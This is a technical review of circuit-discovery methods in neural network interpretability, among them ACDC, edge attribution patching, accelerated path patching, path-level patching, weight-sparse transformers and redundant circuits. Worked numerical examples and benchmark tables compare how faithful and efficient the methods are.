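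The kernel score that Hamblin and colleagues used is also based on activation and gradient, which gives it some protection, but deleting kernels can still switch on channels that were off for a particular image. This would show up in a comparison of the hidden channels before and after pruning, but not in a comparison of the target channel alone. A related concern is that language-model circuits can perform well without being faithful.

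### Do images with the same cluster path follow the same route?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler hypothesise that if two images share a cluster path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts. They say their method finds correlations and offers no causal guarantees, and they acknowledge that images near a cluster boundary can share a path despite subtle differences.

If two images had exactly the same activations at one layer, the network would compute the same values from that layer for both. Images in the same cluster have only similar activations, so later computations can differ. Suppose a layer's activations are (5, 4.5) for one image and (4.5, 5) for another, and both are in the same cluster. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is active for the first image and inactive for the second, so a route through that neuron is open for only one of them. The terrier and cylinder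 result also shows that similar activations in one channel can arise through different earlier links. Clustering whole layers may separate such cases, but only if there are enough clusters.

A simple test would replace an image's activations at one layer with the centre of their cluster and run the rest of the network. If the output stayed the same, the differences within the cluster would not matter much for that answer. This tests only the computation after that layer, not how earlier layers produced activations in that cluster.

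One could adapt the terrier experiment to test the whole route. One would take images with the same cluster path, prune the network to preserve its answer on half of them, and test the pruned network on the other half and on images that get the same answer but have a different cluster path. If the cluster path reflects a shared route, the pruned network should work much better on the images with the same path. Both test groups should be equally similar to the images used for pruning, because otherwise a difference in similarity could explain the result.

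One could also compare the routes directly using the method from *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026). For each chain of neurons, it multiplies together the gradients along the links and the change in the input, and averages this product as the input moves from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output. The method measures them with the whole network intact, so they can add up even though the effects of removing paths one at a time don't.

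Strong paths from a neuron to an output can cancel each other. In a network that recognises digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was active on threes but contributed little to the score for "3". Its 16,384 paths to that score included large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Two images could therefore give the same net effect, one through weak paths and the other through strong paths that cancel. Neither cluster numbers nor the neuron's total contribution would reliably distinguish them.

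The method can find the k strongest paths without listing every path. Liu and colleagues ran it on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths. One could count how many of the strongest paths two images share, then compare that count between pairs from the same cluster path and pairs that only get the same answer. The count would depend on the baseline, and the strongest paths might contribute only a small part of the total. Path patching on the shared paths could then test whether both answers depend on them.

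## Cheap scores before path patching

Some screens are designed to predict what patching would find on a particular task, so researchers can check them directly against patching results.

### The cost of testing every link

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a program called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It starts with the whole network and works backward from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming links one at a time, replacing the value each link carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the original network, using KL divergence. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the link and runs all later tests without it.

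ACDC runs the model on a batch of prompts up to once per link to reduce the about 32,000 links in GPT-2 small to the 68 in its greater-than circuit. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 12 times as many links, and each run takes roughly ten times as much computation, so the same search would take more than 100 times as long.

The order of the tests can also affect the result. If two links do the same job and only one is needed, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Small losses can add up. With τ = 0.01, 100 deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 0.9 in total. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and that its results depend heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts. So a method that uses less compute isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with ACDC.

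### Estimating the effect of patching from a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching each link instead of measuring it. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), is a first-order approximation: for a small change, the effect on the output is roughly the change times the slope. Let e_clean and e_corr be the vectors that a link carries on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let L be a measure of the answer, such as the logit gap between two names. The score is

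(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean.

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how fast L changes with each number in the vector. If the vector changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the scores for all links. EAP then keeps the k links with the largest absolute scores.

The EAP formula resembles a virtual weight, which is also a dot product between what one component writes and what another reads. But a virtual weight only measures the connection between those two components, while the gradient also includes how the reader and everything after it affect the chosen answer. If a head strongly reads what an earlier neuron writes, but the head's output doesn't affect the logit gap, the virtual weight is large but the gradient is zero, so the EAP score is zero.

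The slope at the clean prompt can be misleading if the effect levels off. Suppose L equals e up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If e is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L from 1 to 0. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The variant EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts. Here the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct. In a real network, EAP-IG takes these steps between the input embeddings, and the estimate is usually not exact. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the averaging is meant to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

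Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, using hand-traced circuits as the reference. EAP recovered the circuit best on two tasks, and ACDC did best on the third. But EAP's scores poorly matched the effects they are meant to estimate. They checked this on the docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

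Both results can be true because recovering a circuit only requires the right links to rank near the top, not to have exact scores. Syed and colleagues also point out that the hand-traced reference circuits contain mistakes. They found that running EAP first and then ACDC on only the links EAP kept did better than EAP alone, and they recommend using the two methods in that order.

### Removing heads before path patching

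Accelerated Path Patching, the method in *APP*, discards whole attention heads before the causal tests begin. It builds on FLAP, a pruning algorithm for making language models smaller, which scores heads by the size of their weights and by statistics of their activations. FLAP often removes heads that matter only for a specific task. The researchers therefore added a contrastive version, which scores each weight by

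|W_ij| × ‖X_clean − X_corr‖.

X stands for the activations that the weight multiplies, on clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its input over two tokens is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (−1, 5) on the corrupted one. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the score is 2.5. A head that behaves the same way on both prompts scores near zero.

An appendix instead defines the contrast as the difference between separate FLAP scores for the clean and corrupted prompts. This definition could miss a signal that changes sign but not size. If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the formula above uses a difference of 4, while subtracting the two sizes gives zero. Some inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit send such signals.

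The contrast makes the screen more selective. In GPT-2 small, ordinary FLAP could remove an average of 45% of the heads while keeping 87% of those that full path patching selects. The contrastive version removed 68% and kept 86%. But it can discard necessary heads that behave the same way on both prompts, such as previous-token heads. Accelerated Path Patching therefore runs both versions, stops each one near a point where further pruning would sharply reduce performance, and applies path patching to every head that either version kept.

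The researchers tested this on five tasks in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The combined screen removed 56% to 74% of the heads, with an average of 65%. (The abstract gives 56% as the average, but in the results it is the minimum.) The whole procedure needed 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations than full path patching, and the savings in computing time followed a similar pattern. The savings can exceed the share of heads removed because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 35% of the heads leaves only about 12% of the pairs.

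The table compares the resulting circuits with those from full path patching, which serve as the reference for recall and precision.

| Task | Heads in GPT-2 small, full / accelerated | Recall | Precision | Average recall, four models | Average precision, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 / 19 | 86% | 95% | 66% | 86% |
| Greater-than | 8 / 18 | 88% | 39% | 78% | 56% |
| Pronoun | 5 / 5 | 80% | 80% | 52% | 65% |
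| Repeated name | 22 / 16 | 68% | 93% | 62% | 69% |
| Docstring | 36 / 26 | 67% | 92% | 61% | 83% |

The screen caused only some of these losses. On the repeated-name task in GPT-2 small, it kept 20 of the 22 heads in the full circuit, but five of those 20 then failed during path patching, leaving 15 in the final circuit. One possible cause is that a head's effect must exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations for the head to be included. Suppose this number is 2, one head has an effect of 1, another has an effect of 0.5, and the rest have none. The cut-off is about 0.20 among 144 heads, so both pass, but it rises to about 0.55 among 20 heads, so the second one fails. The researchers also chose the settings for the full and accelerated searches separately, which could produce different circuits even without a screen.

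Low recall does not always mean a worse circuit. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 large, the accelerated method found about a third of the heads in the full circuit. Its 23 heads still restored 80% of the logit gap, while the full method's 73 restored 74%. Different sets of heads may produce the same behaviour. The full method is also an imperfect reference, because it is an automated form of path patching. On the Mary-and-John task it selected 21 heads, while manual path patching selected 15, with 14 in common.

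The pruning score doesn't depend on the output, except through the choice of where to stop. A head whose activations change a lot between the prompts can score highly even if no later component uses the change. Path patching can remove such heads afterwards. The pruning method also leaves out MLPs, so it can't trace paths through them.

### Comparing each contribution with the sum

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction backward from one ordinary run. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of contributions, and their method keeps a link if its contribution lies close to that sum. For a sum y = z₁ + … + z_m, they define

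proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0),

where the bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute entries. A link's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the contributions.

Suppose the contributions are (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (4, 2), which has size 6. Their distances from the sum are 2, 4 and 6, so their proximities are 4, 2 and 0, and their importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The third contribution supplies half of the sum's second entry, but its importance is zero because it reduces the first entry.

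The search starts at the final vector in the stream and keeps all links whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03. It then repeats this for every vector those links come from. Ferrando and Voita report that the search takes 5 seconds for 50 Mary-and-John prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC.

EAP measures whether a contribution affects the choice between two answers, but this score does not. Suppose the contributions (50, 0) and (0, 1) sum to (50, 1), and only the second entry determines which name the model prefers. Their importances are 0.98 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.03 would discard the second contribution, the only one that affects the choice.

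On the Mary-and-John sentences, the method mostly found the known heads, along with several others that were active in nearly every example. Comparing these results with those for sentences with three different names removed the heads that were active in both cases. Previous-token heads were about equally important for both kinds of sentence, which a patching experiment that contrasts the two could easily miss.

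Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrasting input chosen. Their example is the greater-than task, where earlier researchers replaced the starting year with one ending in 01. Information Flow Routes found the same important heads for both years, but some became less important when the year ended in 00. Finding the same heads for both years doesn't contradict the earlier patching experiments, because the heads may be active in both cases but carry information about different years. Comparing how often the heads are active would miss this difference, which patching can detect.

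### Gradients that agree across paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to find the components behind a task without corrupted prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, assumes that different wordings of the same task produce gradients with some directions in common:

1. Take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each. For every paraphrase, calculate the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average the five gradients for each prompt.
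2. In each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the MLP's weight matrices as another. Use singular value decomposition to find the few gradient directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of the block's gradients.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying its share of these directions by the consistency of the block's gradients.

For N gradients g_i, the consistency of a block is

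‖(1/N) Σ g_i/‖g_i‖‖.

It is 1 if all gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. Its square is the average cosine between all pairs of gradients, including each gradient with itself. This cosine is between the model's gradients on different prompts, not between what one component writes and what another reads.

To see how the share works, suppose a block has two heads with two weights each and a single important direction, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The first head's squared entries add up to 0.8, and the second's to 0.2. Dividing each sum by two, the number of weights per head, gives 0.4 and 0.1. If the block's consistency is 0.6, multiplying by it gives scores of 0.24 and 0.06.

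In GPT-2 small, all of the method's top ten heads for the Mary-and-John task were among the 26 in the known circuit, the same result as EAP-IG. On four other tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that patching up to ten of its top-ranked heads affected the answer more than patching those chosen by EAP and its variants. Two simpler scores, based only on the size or the consistency of the same gradients, did much worse. On four of six tasks, consistency alone was no better than a random ranking over most of its range. The useful information seems to come mainly from the shared directions.

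The method avoids corrupted prompts, but it still depends on the researcher's choice of paraphrases and task loss. Paraphrases also don't remove all the effects of wording. On the Mary-and-John task, gradients for paraphrases of one prompt differed, on average, 57% as much as gradients for different prompts. The method also ranks components, not the links between them, so finding those links would require another method.

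### Directions taken from the answers

In EAP, the gradient provides the direction that matters for the answer. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, instead get this direction by running the model on the two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", without any other text. Let Δr be the difference between the resulting vectors in the last layer, and let Δw be the difference in what a component writes on the clean and corrupted prompts. The component's direct score is

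S = Δw · Δr/‖Δr‖.

If Δw is (3, 4) and Δr is (0, 2), the score is 4. Saurez and colleagues first convert Δr into the component's own space, which they say avoids noise from the component's output matrix. But the dot product is the same with or without the conversion, so the conversion can't change the score.

A component can also matter by changing what a later head reads. For each link, the method calculates the earlier component's share of the relevant change in the head's query, key or value. These shares add up to 1 for each route, but they can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. UNPACK limits such ratios for the same reason.

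The method then assigns credit to each route. It runs the head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values, and averages the effect of switching each input over all possible orders. This average is called a Shapley value. Finally, the method passes the credit backward through the network.

For simplicity, Saurez and colleagues trace only the final token position. This omits much of the Mary-and-John path, because the previous-token and induction heads act at earlier positions. The method still needs a corrupted prompt, as EAP does, but it doesn't need a backward pass.

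The researchers also used the answer directions to change the model's output. On Mary-and-John sentences, this reduced the probability of the right name to 0.014, compared with 0 for patching. The directions can therefore control the answer, but this experiment doesn't test the links the method selects.

### Strong links in a weak path

All the link scores above can suggest a path that carries no information, because two strong links may carry different information. Suppose component b receives 4 from component a and 3 from component e, and passes both numbers on unchanged. Component c reads only the number from e, component d reads only the number from a, and the output is c + d = 7. Zeroing the link a→b lowers the output by 4, and zeroing the link b→c lowers it by 3. Yet the path a→b→c carries nothing, because c does not read the number from a.

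Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, therefore patch whole paths. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, calculates how a change at the start of a path affects each later component on it. For a path that starts at a and then goes through b, the changes are

Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b).

Here x_a and x_b are the components' normal inputs, and x′_a is a's input on another prompt. The method adds Δ_b to the next component's input and continues along the path to the output, so only the components on the path have to run again. In the example, changing a would alter only the first number from b, so c would not change. Another version of the method removes a's output, so Δ_a = −f_a(x_a). The method uses the same kind of test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defined for path patching, but also searches for the paths to test.

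The search works backward from the output. It tries every earlier component as the next step and measures the partial path's effect on the answer. If the effect reaches a threshold, the search keeps the path and extends it, until it reaches the input embedding. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path's effect is no larger than that of the partial path it extends. This can fail when contributions cancel. If one input to a component pushes the answer up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, removing the component's output has no effect, so the search drops both paths.

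They also tried searching forward from the input, which would let them reuse earlier calculations. But a path that has not yet reached the output has no measurable effect of its own on the answer, so they estimated its effect with a gradient, as in EAP. This worked poorly in the early layers, where mistakes harm a forward search most.

With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the backward search found 97.5% of the components in the known Mary-and-John circuit but only 47.6% of its links. This suggests that finding the right components is much easier than finding how they connect, even for a method that tests complete paths.

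### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods rank links. It measures the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and lower is better. The table gives the CPR / CMD results that Brunello and colleagues reported in November 2025.

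| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Patching individual links | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
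| Isolating Path Effects, removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Isolating Path Effects, other prompt | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The CPR and CMD in a cell don't always describe the same circuits. A curve with an area of 2.24 must have a distance of at least 1.24 from perfect faithfulness, not 0.02. The benchmark presumably selects links differently for the two measures, for example by allowing only helpful links for CPR. A CPR well above 1 means the circuit outperforms the full model on the task, so CMD is the better measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

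By that measure, EAP-IG does best overall. On Qwen2.5, it does much better than patching individual links, although patching measures each link's effect directly. The effects of single links may be a poor guide to how well the links work together. Information Flow Routes does only slightly better than a random ranking on the Mary-and-John sentences in Qwen2.5, as one might expect, since its score isn't tied to the choice between the two names.

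Saurez and colleagues evaluated Circuit Fingerprints with the same two measures, but their results for EAP differ from those above. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5, for example, they report a CMD of 0.05 for EAP instead of 0.15. It is therefore safer to compare Circuit Fingerprints only with the baselines they ran themselves. Across 11 combinations of model and task, Circuit Fingerprints always had a worse CMD than EAP-IG. Compared with EAP, it was better once, equal three times and worse seven times. Most of the gaps were small, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 0.13 and EAP-IG scored 0.05.

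The benchmark also tests paths only indirectly, because it requires a score for each link. Brunello and colleagues had to score each link by summing the scores of all the paths that use it. This discards the information about which links belong together, which is the main reason for testing whole paths.

Isolating Path Effects does well in GPT-2 small when it uses another prompt, but poorly in Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect it found too few links there, because Qwen2.5 has many more layers and the search repeatedly evaluates the same links as parts of different paths. A lower threshold would find more links, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

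## Whether a pruned circuit is the computation the model runs

A circuit can score well on a benchmark and still be a poor explanation of the model. When researchers present a pruned circuit as the way a model does something, they may be making any of four claims:

1. The circuit performs the task on its own.
2. It gives the same outputs as the model, including the model's errors.
3. The model fails without it.
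4. No other circuit does the job equally well.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by adding the outputs of three components, P, Q and R. It answers "yes" if the total is positive.

| Question | Correct answer | P | Q | R | Total | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | No | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| 4 | No | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

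P alone gets all four questions right, so it satisfies the first claim. It fails the second because the model gets question 4 wrong. It fails the third because the totals without P are 1, 1, −1 and 2, so removing P doesn't change the model's answers. It fails the fourth because Q does just as well. A search for the smallest accurate circuit would return P or Q and leave out R, the cause of the model's only error.

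P and R together reproduce all four of the model's answers, but removing both leaves Q, which answers every question correctly. A circuit can therefore reproduce all of the model's answers without being necessary for the task.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits easier to isolate by training models with very few connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training thus removes many of the paths that a weight-based screen would otherwise have to remove, because a zero weight carries no signal on any input.

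They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string. The nodes of their circuits are very small: a neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of one coordinate of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. To find a circuit, they leave the weights unchanged and do the following:

1. Give every node a mask that is either on or off. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text.
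2. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for circuit size. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes a smooth one.
3. Look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

At a given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

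Ablating everything outside the circuits preserved the task loss, which supports the first claim. Ablating only the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, which supports the third.

Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict an error in the unpruned model. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a later head triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and the unpruned model does. This is better evidence for the second claim than a low task loss, because the pruning did not optimise for this error.

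### Circuits that solve the task differently

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the method on models trained on short stories and found circuits that didn't work the way the models did. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task with "him" and "her", and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

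The researcher then changed the pronoun task so that the "correct" word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But the search itself can evidently produce a small, accurate circuit even when the model had no reason to learn the task.

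Other circuits leave out or change part of the original computation. In the unpruned model, one head attends from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit uses this head but has none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node at the last token indicates the gender of the first name, but in the unpruned model its activation there doesn't depend on that name. Another node distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

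Pruned circuits failed most clearly when tested on new prompts. In the simplified Mary-and-John task, the right pronoun matches the gender of the first of two names. The researcher pruned using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 89% of these opposite-gender prompts and 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying only on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the two names had the same gender.

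Layer normalisation probably contributes to these problems. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the model writes 24 in a perpendicular direction. The stream has length √(10² + 24²) = 26, and normalisation divides by this length, so the signal for the right answer is 10/26, or 0.38. If pruning keeps just one of the ten nodes and nothing else, the signal becomes 1/1 = 1, which is stronger than in the full model. Freezing the normalisation at its original scale would make this signal 1/26 instead. When the researcher froze it, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

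The replication replaced the values of pruned nodes with zero instead of their averages, which Gao and colleagues had used, because zeros gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun circuit would then need about 100 nodes. The experiments therefore don't show that the original string and bracket circuits are wrong. The researcher criticizes the pruning method but doesn't settle whether training with sparse weights is useful.

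In the online discussion, one commenter reported similar problems in another kind of circuit graph. With many nodes to choose from, a search can remove a set whose effects cancel in just the way that gives the right answer. Another commenter discussed earlier findings that masks can make even networks with random weights perform vision tasks. They argued that being able to find something useful among enough random parts doesn't make real circuits uninformative. That is true, but one still needs a test to distinguish real circuits from useful combinations of random parts.

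### More modular weights without simpler decisions

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) guarded against some of these problems when comparing dense and pruned vision transformers. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Each layer normalisation had to divide by at least its original scale, so that removing nodes could not amplify the rest. Zhang compared circuits from different models only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well.

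Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained image classifier and then finetuned it to recover accuracy. An algorithm measures the modularity of the weights by dividing each MLP's units into groups and adding up the share of each group's connection weight that goes outside the group. If two groups each have 20% of their weight going outside, the total is 0.4. The modularity gap is the average total for randomly shuffled copies of the same weights minus the total for the original weights, so if the shuffled copies average 1.0, the gap is 0.6.

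For each of 100 image classes, Zhang also looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to that class. The table shows the results. The shared core consists of nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits.

| Measure | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
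| Shared core relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The weights became much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger and no more separate. The pruned circuits did contain about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Much of the added modularity at 70% pruning also came from the positions of the removed weights. When the shuffled copies kept those positions, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

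The search method can strongly affect such comparisons. Without the limit on normalisation, the dense circuits lost much more of their agreement with the model than the 90%-pruned ones did, which would make pruned circuits look smaller. In one pruned model, the circuits were 1.5 percentage points larger than the dense ones when the training images were shuffled, but 6.1 points larger when the images were sorted by class.

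A separate test suggests that the circuits identify what the decisions depend on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without finetuning, then restored some of those inside a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' log-probabilities overall. Restoring the same number of weights in random nodes or other classes' circuits undid at most 42%.

When a method groups components by their weights, clearer groups don't imply simpler or more separate computations. This result applies to pruning after training, and Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights from the start may organise the computation differently. The pruned models were also more sensitive to ablation, which could make their circuits look larger. With a different kind of ablation, one of the 90%-pruned models showed no clear difference in circuit size.

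### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2. They learned masks over the links between heads and MLPs, and set every link outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing its links. On the Mary-and-John task, this gave two circuits that both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 links and share only 96, or 4.1% of the links in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

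Different circuits can reach the same accuracy partly because accuracy only records which name has the higher logit. Suppose ten links each add 1 to the correct name's lead over the other name, and everything else contributes −4. The full model's lead is 6, but keeping any five of the ten links still gives a lead of 1, so the answer is correct. There are 252 ways to choose five links, and some of the resulting circuits have no links in common. Matching the full lead of 6 would require all ten.

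The choice of objective has a similar effect in practice. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask over links, from several random starts. On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest overlap between runs was 6.4% when the objective was to get the right answer and 34.0% when it was to match the full model's output probabilities. The second objective therefore produced more similar circuits, though they were still far from unique.

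They also found a circuit with only three links, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to the value of head 10.7, and then to the output. With every other link set to zero, it ranks the right name above the other on 86.7% of prompts. But Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as lowering the logit of the name it attends to. With no input to its query or key, the head should attend about equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice, once for each mention, and the other name's only once. If this is how the circuit works, it gets the right answer without the signals from the inhibition heads that the known circuit uses.

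Ablations in the full model also suggest that the three links don't work as a single path. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one link already breaks the path, so the further drop in accuracy from removing a second must come from other paths that use that link.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their ablations cast doubt on this. Removing all the links in the first Mary-and-John circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 links in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared links are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

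*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. After a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 was removed, a second run of EAP-IG on the remaining links found only circuits with a faithfulness near zero in all four models. A search with a different objective, or for a much larger circuit, might still have found a faithful one.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different links do different things. They used a task in which five Pythia models copied a token from earlier in the prompt. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and there was also a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits.

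In the smallest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped by an average of 76.3%, and in the largest by 36.6%. But circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency band overlapped by only 79.5% and 38.5%, so most of the differences had little to do with token frequency. Adding links found in only one condition to the links shared by all five raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in the original one.

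In the largest model, the links shared by all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the links found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits share one mechanism and that ACDC selects somewhat different links to represent it.

To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers in which a cue determines whether the model copies from the prompt or answers from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and links specific to one rule did not help with the other.

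The two groups agree that one search doesn't identify a unique set of links, but they disagree about whether different sets represent different mechanisms, partly because they look for a common core in different ways. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, Chen and colleagues found 7,382 links that appeared in at least one Mary-and-John circuit, but only 11 that appeared in all of them. However, a link with an 80% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 1.2% chance of appearing in all 20, compared with a 94% chance of appearing in at least three out of five. Requiring links to appear in every circuit can therefore miss a core that the three-out-of-five rule would probably find.

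The objectives also differ. Chen and colleagues looked for dissimilar circuits that get the right answer, while Makou and colleagues used a method designed to preserve the full output distribution. Both results can therefore be right, because very different circuits may exist even if ordinary searches mostly find variations on one mechanism. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the variation comes from redundancy in the model or from the many ways to choose a small circuit.

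### Backup components and discarded links

Redundancy can also make a real link look useless. Suppose a main component contributes 3 to an output and a backup can contribute 2, but the output uses only the larger of the two. Removing the main component lowers the output from 3 to 2, so its effect seems to be 1. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the output by 3, so testing one component at a time underestimates the main component and misses the backup.

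The Mary-and-John circuit works somewhat like this, because other heads take over the copying when the three main name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Their method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads. The score is

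effect with the main heads removed − effect in the intact model.

In the example above, the backup's effect rises from 0 to 2, so its score is 2. A component with no role has an effect of 0 both times, so its score is 0. The researchers measure the effect on the whole output distribution, so they don't need to know the right answer. Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 2 evaluations of the model.

They tested how well different scores rank the eight known backup heads among 141 candidate heads. For each score, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

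| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score measured only after removal | 0.767 |
| Change in effect after removal | 0.941 |

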